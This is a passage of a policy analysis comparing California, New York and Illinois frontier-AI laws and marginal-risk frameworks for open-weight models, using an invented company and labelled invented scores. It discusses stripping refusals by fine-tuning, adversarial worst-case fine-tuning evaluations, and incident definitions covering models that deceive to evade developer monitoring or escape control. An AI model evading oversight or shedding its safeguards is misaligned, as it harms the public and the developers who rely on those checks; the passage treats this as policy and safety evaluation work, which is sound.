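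Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and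 colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

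| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same, with a link to New York | Same as California |
| Full duties | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Lighter duties | Other developers of such models | Same, except academic research at New York colleges | Same as California |
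| What a large developer assesses | Whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| What it publishes | Framework; report on each new or substantially modified model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Yearly, of compliance |
| Modification by others | Part of the definition of "deploy"; no test required | Same | Same |
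| Tools added by others | Part of the definition of "deploy"; no test required | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available in similar form elsewhere. It also seems to exclude an attack on a hospital by a hacker who uses a modified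 model and supervises each step, because the model is acting under human oversight.

### Publishing weights as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company that posts its model's weights online makes the model available for all four purposes. The New York and Illinois laws use the same phrase.

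The definition of deployment also affects what counts as a catastrophic risk, which includes harm that a developer materially contributes to by deploying a model. Since deployment includes making the model available for modification, foreseeable harm from a fine-tuned copy should count. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion would not help the developer if the model planned and ran an attack through someone else's agent program.

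A developer that considers only the version it releases takes a narrow view of its legal duty to assess risk. A prosecutor could argue this, but would have to rely on the laws' definitions, because no provision expressly requires the developer to fine-tune the model or connect it to tools.

Giving someone a model mainly so that it can be developed or evaluated does not count as deployment. Tidewater, the invented company from the earlier examples, could give its weights to an outside red team and let the team train the model not to refuse requests. It would not have to publish a report until Tidewater released the model.

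In Illinois the exception also covers "researching" the model, so a company might publish weights under a research-only license and claim that it had not deployed them. The better reading is that the exception covers giving the model to particular people who study it, since a company that lets anyone download a file can't know each downloader's main purpose. But the text does not rule out the company's argument.

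### What the framework must cover

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. None of the ten mentions added tools, the removal of refusals, or fine-tuning by other people. The one that deals with tampering is about the security of unreleased weights.

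The most useful requirement for open-weight models is that the framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards before deciding to deploy. If Tidewater relies mainly on trained refusals that anyone can remove in an afternoon, it could hardly call them adequate for an open release without considering what happens once they are removed.

Yet Tidewater could write either of these sentences in its framework:

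- "Before we publish weights, we train away the model's refusals and test it with a browser, a terminal and a debugger."
- "We test each model in the form in which we release it."

Both sentences describe how Tidewater assesses risk, so the second would probably satisfy California's law as well as the first would. But the first commits the company to tests that all three states could penalize it for skipping, so a cautious lawyer might recommend the second.

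Tidewater could also drop its promise to fine-tune. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so Tidewater could drop the promise in June, publish the weights two weeks later, and explain the change in July. No state would have to approve its reasons.

New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, compared with California's requirement to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer of open models that did not mention modification would therefore be in a weaker position in New York. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could ask developers which modified versions they tested, how much fine-tuning they did and which tools they supplied. Ordering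 them to run a test would be harder to justify, because the additional requirements the act mentions concern reporting and publication.

### The report at release

When a frontier developer deploys a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. For a smaller developer the report contains only basic facts:

- the developer's website
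- a way to contact it
- the release date
- supported languages
- types of output, such as text or images
- intended uses
- general restrictions on use

A smaller developer can therefore publish the weights of a model above the threshold without reporting anything about what the model can do. The restrictions on use will often be license terms, which someone who wants to misuse the model can ignore.

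A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these summaries in an ordinary model card. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make releases easier to compare, but only if developers tested similar versions.

The report is due at release, so it can contain only what the developer learned before then. Tidewater could report how its model scored without refusals, with tools, and after a stated amount of fine-tuning, but not what other people would do with the weights a year later. It would not have to update the report to cover what they did.

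A frontier developer must produce a new report only when it releases a substantially modified version itself. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. Tidewater might count any further training on biology data, while another company might count only a new generation of models. Smaller frontier developers must produce the same report but have no framework, so they have no published test to apply.

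It's also unclear whether adding tools can produce a modified version. Executive Order 14110 treated a model as one component of a larger system. SB 53 instead defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could arguably include an agent program sold with the weights. If so, Tidewater might have to produce a second report when it releases its old model with a new agent program. A developer could answer that the laws define a frontier model by its training, which the agent program did not change.

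The ban on false or misleading statements may matter more than the report's list of contents. It covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Suppose Tidewater finds that its model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon once someone removes the refusals. If it publishes only the low score of the original version, which still refuses, it may have misled the public. If it never tested the modified version, it could more easily claim good faith. The rule therefore discourages developers from hiding bad results without giving them a reason to run the tests that would reveal those results.

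Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Tidewater could, for example, redact a fine-tuning recipe but publish the resulting score.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have access to expertise in frontier model safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

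The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, but the act does not require the auditor to test the model. If Tidewater promised to test a version without refusals, the auditor can ask for records showing whether it did. If Tidewater promised only to test the released version, the auditor can give it a clean report after confirming that it did so.

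Illinois also requires developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years". This period is easy to determine for a hosted model, because deployment ends when the company shuts it down. For an open-weight model, deployment might end when the company deletes its download page, or never, since other people can keep sharing the weights.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither adds an audit requirement to SB 53. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI risks. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An organization could offer to fine-tune open-weight models and test the results, but the act does not require anyone to hire it. The office of Senator Jerry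 McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary.

SB 813 could still be useful to downstream developers. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of a model, the court can treat an audit under the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A hospital software firm that fine-tunes an open model could pay for an assessment of its own version and use it in its defense. That gives the firm some reason to test a version the original developer never saw.

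The companion law requires auditors to register with the state and, from 2029, will bar unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two laws as a first step toward mandatory audits. If California requires them, legislators will have to decide whether an audit should check paperwork, as in Illinois, or include tests of the model and its likely modifications.

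### Incidents involving copies the developer cannot see

All frontier developers, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

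The last kind of incident mostly concerns models on the developer's own computers, since the developer does not monitor downloaded copies. The other kinds generally require actual harm, so if someone uploads a copy altered to stop refusing requests and thousands of people download it, the original developer has nothing to report yet. California legislators had considered a broader rule but narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis.

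Suppose Tidewater has revenue of $2 billion and publishes a model above the threshold in March 2027. In May a stranger trains away its refusals and uploads the result. In August a criminal uses that copy to make a chemical weapon, which seriously injures 60 people. On September 1 the police tell Tidewater which model the criminal used. Tidewater would probably have to report to New York and Illinois by September 4 and to California by September 16.

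The company could dispute this by arguing that the criminal's success was not foreseeable, that the model only repeated information from public websites, or that the stranger's copy was no longer one of "its" models. The last argument is the hardest to settle because the laws do not define when a modified version stops being the original developer's model. They require a developer to report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, which seems to cover a copy with the same architecture and nearly the same weights.

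Tidewater might never have learned of the incident without the call from the police. In California, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the other two states, it runs from no later than the day the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. None of the laws requires Tidewater to look for incidents. It can search Hugging Face for public derivatives, download them and test them, but it cannot see private copies. Even public copies often have no record of the model they were derived from, so investigators may not be able to connect them with Tidewater. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps if a victim or researcher knows which model was involved.

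The report can be short, giving only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and a plain description. If Tidewater had tested a version without refusals before the release, it could add those results. Tidewater could not tell the state how many people had the copy or what else they had done with it.

License terms might also affect what a developer must report. The first kind of incident requires "unauthorized" modification but has no minimum number of injuries. If Tidewater's license allows any change, the stranger's modification was authorized. If the license forbids removing safeguards, the modification was arguably unauthorized, and a single injury might be enough to require a report. Read literally, the wording would make developers with strict licenses report more than those with permissive ones, although legislators were probably thinking of hackers who tamper with a company's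 servers.

### How fine-tuning counts toward the threshold

A model crosses the threshold when its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large training effort into smaller ones.

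Counting the operations is simple when one company does all the training. If Tidewater trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Tidewater has a frontier model. Once a developer exceeds the threshold for a model, it keeps its duties for that model even if its later work uses little computing, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

The laws are much less clear about what happens when different people do the training. They do not specify who "the developer" is in the counting rule. California and New York also define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the required computing power. This could be read to count only the person's own training, or to also count the operations that went into the original model, because the counting rule includes the original run.

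Three hypothetical firms show the difference. The first fine-tunes a smaller open model heavily on chemistry data, the second makes a small change to Tidewater's larger model from the SB 1047 example, and the third gives Tidewater's model a terminal and a browser.

| Firm | Original training | Firm's own training | Total | Frontier developer if all training counts? | Frontier developer if only its own counts? |
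|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuner | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| Light fine-tuner | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²² | 2.0001 × 10²⁶ | Probably | No |
| Tool builder | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

Counting all the training makes more sense for the heavy fine-tuner, because the finished model is over the threshold and the company that trained the original never built a frontier model. If only each firm's own operations counted, the finished model would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and no one would have to report on it. But the phrase about what the person "has used" favors the fine-tuner, which used less than a third of the required amount.

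Under the same rule, a two-person startup that spent $7,500 fine-tuning a customer-service chatbot could count as having "trained" a frontier model. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so they are very unlikely to have intended this result.

A court could avoid both problems by treating a firm as the frontier developer only if its own training takes the model past the compute threshold. The heavy fine-tuner would then be responsible for its model, and the startup would not. This is probably the most sensible result, but the laws don't contain this rule. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuners.

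Illinois' definition differs slightly. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the act. Because it omits the words about what the person has used, it is easier to argue that the original training counts. A firm could still answer that it did not use that computing power itself.

The uncertainty would matter little to the startup in practice. With revenue below $500 million, it would at most have to publish the basic report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow rules that protect whistleblowers. The uncertainty matters more for a supermarket chain with billions in revenue. If the chain lightly fine-tuned Tidewater's model for its shopping app and all the training counted, it would be a *large* frontier developer, because the revenue test includes grocery sales. It would then need a framework and,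 in Illinois, a yearly audit. A company in this position has good reason to ask a lawyer or wait for clearer rules.

The tool builder has a stronger case that the laws don't cover it, since it didn't train a model. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* likewise says the Illinois law is not aimed at AI tools that most businesses build or customize in-house. A loosely worded provision in the New York and Illinois laws could still concern the firm. Both laws require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and the penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without one. Neither law defines "large frontier model". Since only large frontier developers have to file, the clause probably doesn't apply to a firm that only runs someone else's model.

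This leaves a gap in responsibility for tools. The tool builder does not have to report, even though it may turn a model that answers questions into one that can break into a network. Tidewater must report, but it finished its tests before the tool existed.

If someone merges two models by averaging their weights, and each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the total training behind the merged model is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But the person who merged them may have done no training, and the counting rule refers to only one original training run. A court could decide either way on whether the merged model is a frontier model.

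Firms that fine-tune a model may also be unable to calculate the total computing used, because the original developer may not have published its share. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027 and annually after that. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and consider whether people can tell in advance if the law covers them. It could recommend a clear rule for fine-tuners, but legislators would have to adopt it.

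### Developers and modifiers outside the laws

Most models fall outside these laws because their training used too little computing power. Only a handful had exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Illinois passed its law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is well below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations even on the generous assumption that each chip performed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI is large enough for the full duties, but they apply only to its frontier models.

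gpt-oss-120b would cross the threshold only if someone added more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Removing its refusals or teaching it a specialist subject takes far less training, so none of the laws would apply to the modified copy. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation.

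Distilled models can fall outside for the same reason, because the counting rule does not clearly include the larger model's computing.

A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties. Revenue is a poor measure of what such a developer can build. A startup with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model and publish its weights without a framework or a risk summary. The laws' main penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish the basic report would not face the million-dollar fine.

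Anonymous modifiers are even harder to reach. Even if someone who lightly fine-tunes a model counts as a frontier developer, the state may know only their username on a hosting site. The attorney general would have to identify the person, who would almost certainly have revenue below $500 million. None of the laws requires Hugging Face or any other platform to check who uploads a model, ask what they changed, or remove a dangerous version.

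On paper, the laws apply to foreign developers. Crowell & Moring read all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York's law applies to models that people develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so a copy of a Chinese model on a laptop in Brooklyn might be enough for the law to cover its developer. A foreign company with American customers, offices or investors would have reasons to comply.

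A company that only posts its weights online may have none of these. A state that sued it and won would still have to collect the money abroad. The separate fine for failing to file a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so the laws may have the least effect on the developers whose models people most want to modify.

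## What is an open model compared with when its marginal risk is judged?

An open-weight model's marginal risk depends on what people could already do without it. NTIA compared open models with closed ones, with other technologies and with earlier open models. NIST compares them with the tools an attacker already has, and the state laws exclude information that people can find without AI. A model can look safe under one comparison and dangerous under another. Later modification complicates all these comparisons, because people can fine-tune the older models too.

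### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of marginal risk, which it defines as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Bommasani and Kapoor had already recommended this comparison in a policy brief.

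Some studies of AI risk did not compare what people could do with a model to what they could do without it. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people can also find that information online. A researcher who reports only the model's answers has not shown that the model added anything.

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a method from computer security, where analysts describe a threat before they decide how to defend against it. They tried out their six-step framework on two kinds of misuse.

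| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
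| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms remove shared images |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful use by attackers | Fine-tuned models make images of chosen people, with documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can use AI to find flaws too | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops |
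| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The first judgement dates from February 2024, and open models have since become far better at finding flaws, so an analyst would have to repeat the fourth step today. Much of the added risk for sexual images comes from modification, so a test of the original model would have missed it. Once someone fine-tunes an image model on pictures of a particular woman and shares it, people with no technical skill can use it.

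Kapoor and colleagues list easy customization among the distinctive properties of open models and note that users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. But the framework has no separate step for modification, so an analyst could complete all six steps without fine-tuning anything.

The researchers also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not fully covered the steps. Several of the researchers worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in a demanding standard of proof. The standard is still reasonable, because nobody can show an increase in risk without measuring the baseline.

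The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and does not cover unforeseen dangers. The analyst must also choose the baseline, which can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through a hosted interface. If the baseline is a hosted interface, they warn, the analyst should check how well the host's safeguards work instead of assuming they are effective.

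### NTIA's three conditions

Five months later NTIA adopted a stricter definition. In its report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model has open weights than when it has closed weights.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from non-AI technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
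3. Future open models would add the risk to what already released open models make possible.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It considered the third condition the most relevant to policies that restrict weights, because a restriction can do little about models that people have already downloaded.

A risk counts as marginal only if the open model adds to it under every comparison, so one comparison in which the model adds nothing is enough to rule the risk out. Suppose a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters writes fraudulent emails as well as one with 100 billion. The larger model's emails then add no marginal risk under the second condition, however many people they deceive. NTIA excluded small models from its assessment because of the order's size requirement, but it still used them as a baseline for larger ones.

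The first condition has two possible meanings. An official could compare a new open model with the best closed model on the market, or with the same model kept on its developer's servers. The first comparison shows whether attackers would gain anything from switching to the new model. The second shows what risk publishing the weights adds, which a developer needs to know when choosing between hosting the model and publishing it.

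NTIA also did not specify whether to compare models as released or after modification.

### NIST's baseline

NIST's 2025 draft guidance covers only the "additional or novel" misuse risk that a model introduces. Practice 1.3 recommends that developers assess a model's marginal risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing models and other digital tools. The practice applies to both open and closed models.

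The baseline therefore depends on the attacker. A new model might add little for a foreign intelligence service, which may have skilled hackers and private software, but a great deal for a teenager who has only a search engine and a free chatbot. NIST asks for a separate assessment of each threat profile, which keeps assessors from overlooking the teenager's gain when the intelligence service gains little.

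NIST also recommends considering whether the model would make attacks cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale. A model that writes the same malicious program as an existing tool, but at a hundredth of the cost, could still add risk.

A fine-tuned copy of an older model that anyone can download is an existing tool, although NIST does not mention such copies here. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that the attacker can get past its safeguards. Developers first assess marginal risk before training, and the available tools may be better by the time they release the model, so NIST recommends updating the estimate when circumstances change.

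### The exclusions in state law

California's SB 53 has a baseline too, but does not use the term "marginal risk". In the text AGORA reproduces, catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information a model gives if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly contain the same exclusion.

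The states therefore exclude other companies' general-purpose models from the baseline. Tidewater, the invented company from the earlier examples, could compare its model's answer with a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not with DeepSeek's model or another company's closed model. The states are stricter here than NTIA and NIST, which both include existing models in the baseline.

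The meaning of "substantially similar form" could be disputed. Suppose Tidewater's model takes facts from forty scientific papers, corrects their mistakes and adapts the procedure to the equipment in the user's garage. Tidewater could argue that every fact was already public. The state could answer that no website offered anything like the finished instructions. The state's argument seems stronger, because the exclusion refers to the form of the information as well as its content.

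It is also unclear whether a model's answer counts as already available once somebody posts it on a public forum. If the forum counts as the source, each posted answer reduces the risk that later developers have to consider. Narrow scientific models raise a similar problem because the laws define a foundation model as one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A public model trained only on protein data probably falls outside that definition, so Tidewater might be able to count information from it as already available.

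This exclusion covers only information. If a model can carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, Tidewater cannot use the exclusion for that risk by showing that hackers already have software that does the same.

The laws also exclude risk from lawful activity of the federal government. A third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion is about causation, but applying it may still require comparing the model with others. Evaluators could run the same agent program with Tidewater's model and then with a much weaker one. If the attack succeeded nearly as often with the weaker model, the agent program probably contributed more to its success than Tidewater's model did. Other models would then affect the result, even though the exclusion for public information does not cover them.

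This third exclusion probably does not cover fine-tuning, because it refers to "other software" and fine-tuning changes the model's own weights.

### One model against several baselines

Suppose Tidewater wants to publish a new open model. Its testers give inexperienced volunteers 100 harmless laboratory-planning problems that resemble steps in dangerous work. One group has only web search, and each of the other groups also has one version of a model. The testers prepare a modified version of every model by fine-tuning it on laboratory manuals and connecting it to scientific software, with the same budget for each. They fine-tune the closed model through its developer's service. All the scores are invented.

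| Help available | Model as released | Model fine-tuned, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 | 20 (no model to modify) |
| Best closed model | 30 | 55 |
| Best earlier open model | 22 | 48 |
| Tidewater's new open model | 26 | 60 |

Tidewater decides in advance that a gain of 10 points or more is substantial. The next table shows its new model's lead over each baseline.

| Baseline | Both as released | Both modified |
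|---|---|---|
| Web search only | +6 | +40 |
| Best closed model | −4 | +5 |
| Best earlier open model | +4 | +12 |

If Tidewater tests only the released versions, it finds no substantial gain over any of the three baselines, but the modified versions show a substantial gain over two of them.

If an official applied NTIA's conditions and compared the new model with the best closed one, the gain would be only 5 points. The risk would not count as marginal, despite the 40-point gain over web search. But if Tidewater could host its model and screen the fine-tuning data so that customers could reach a score of only 35, publishing the weights would add 25 points, and the risk would meet all three conditions.

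Under NIST's approach, the result depends on whether attackers can get the modified closed model. If they can, Tidewater's model adds 5 points over it. If the closed model's developer checks customers' identities and blocks this kind of fine-tuning, the attackers' best existing tool is the modified open model, and the gain is 12 points. Web search is the nearest match to the baseline in state law, and the gain over web search is 40 points.

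Tidewater also has to compare modified models with modified models. If it compared its own model as released, which scores 26, with the best fine-tuned version of the earlier open model, which scores 48, the new model would appear 22 points weaker than what people already have. But anyone could fine-tune the new model to score 60.

A critic could make the opposite mistake and compare the new model's 60 with the earlier model's original 22. Modifying the earlier model already added 26 of those 38 points, so the new model adds only 12.

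The testers also have to put the same effort into both models. If they spend three weeks on the new model and an afternoon on the old one, part of the gap in scores will come from the extra effort. The public may also have spent a year improving the old model and uploaded a better version than the testers can build. That version is the right baseline because attackers can download it today. Tidewater should then add a safety margin to the new model's score, since the public will improve that model too.

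A closed model is a less stable baseline than an open one because its developer can change it. Suppose Tidewater publishes its model's weights because the model is only 5 points ahead of the closed model. A month later, the closed model's developer tightens its screening, and the most customers can get from that model falls from 55 points to 35. Tidewater's model is now 25 points ahead, and Tidewater cannot withdraw the weights.

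### The ratchet objection

Comparing each new model with the latest models can let a large risk build up in small steps. Suppose five companies publish open models one after another, and the models score 28, 36, 44, 52 and 60 on Tidewater's test after modification. Web search alone still scores 20. Each model raises the best score so far by 8 points, which is less than the 10-point limit, so each company can call its marginal risk small. Together the models add 40 points, and no company has had to justify that total.

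The ratchet objection is that if a new model is compared with existing open models, the baseline can rise with each release but cannot fall, because published weights stay public. Companies do make such comparisons, as OpenAI did when it measured gpt-oss against other open models.

NTIA anticipated part of the problem when it cautioned that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because "equally unsafe systems already exist". It also said that governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

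But the caveat does not change the three conditions. The fifth model's 8-point gain would still be small under the third condition, and NTIA wanted officials to consider whether future models presented "substantially greater" marginal risks before restricting them. NTIA set no limit on the total, so an official who took the caveat seriously would know that the fifth model might be unsafe but would have no rule for what to do about it.

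NTIA's approach measures the right quantity for a decision about the fifth release alone, though. By the time the fifth company is ready to publish, people already have the model that scores 52, so stopping the release would prevent an 8-point increase, not a 40-point one. But officials setting a policy for all five releases need to know the total increase before the first release.

NIST's draft also allows risk to build up across releases, because it includes existing models in the baseline. Developers can set a risk tolerance, but the guidance covers only additional risk, so a company could apply its tolerance to each release separately. The state laws limit this buildup better, at least for risks from information that models provide, because information available from other foundation models does not raise the baseline.

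Small increases in capability are also safer than one large jump if society uses the time between them to build defences. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their fifth step for this reason. Software firms, for example, could use the second model to find and fix flaws before the third arrives. This argument is weaker where defences take years to build, as they may against biological weapons.

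A developer could guard against the ratchet by setting two limits. Tidewater might allow a model to score no more than 10 points above the best earlier open model and no more than 30 above web search. The first three models in the series would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would be 32 points above web search, even though it is only 8 points better than the third. This works only if the other companies observe a similar limit. If one of them publishes the fourth model anyway, Tidewater can refuse to publish the fifth, but the fourth, which scores 52 points, will already be public.

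### A laboratory trial against the internet alone

Measuring people's performance in a real laboratory is much harder than comparing invented scores. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests or answers.

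For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that carries a fluorescent protein. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The researchers then judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was success in three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

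Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so language models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

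The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025.

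AISI compared models with experts, while Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who did not. The second comparison bears more directly on NTIA's 2024 claim that models gave no more help than the internet. The results suggest that novices do not easily gain the skill that a model shows on written questions. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and lists of materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

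The trial provides much less evidence about modified open models, because all the models were closed and nobody fine-tuned them on laboratory data. Switching off classifiers also does not remove the refusals that a model learned in training. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case or what models can do with added tools. This limit could matter a lot for the DNA task, where wrong sequences held people back. In the pilot studies that NIST cites, models handled DNA sequences better when they could run specialist software.

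The trial also used web search as its only baseline. A developer could use it as evidence on NTIA's second condition, but it doesn't measure whether a new open model adds anything beyond what closed models or earlier open ones provide. Measuring that would require at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a modified earlier model, and one with the internet and a modified new model.

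Such a trial would have to be far larger. Using a standard approximation and a one-sided 5% test, if 6.6% of a comparison group succeeded, researchers would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Three groups would mean about 750 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. The difference between two successive models might well be smaller than a doubling.

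## What has testing of modified open models found?

The most detailed public test of a modified open model is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and found that it still did worse on most tests than o3, a closed model the company already offered. Few other developers have published anything similar. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models with agent tools, but mostly in the form their developers released. Researchers have also tested safeguards built into the weights. One of these, removing dangerous material from the training data, can withstand a lot of retraining, but users can supply the missing information in the prompt.

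### Why OpenAI fine-tuned its own model

Developers of earlier open models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most harm such an attacker could do with gpt-oss. NIST's Practice 4.1 recommends a similar approach.

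The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

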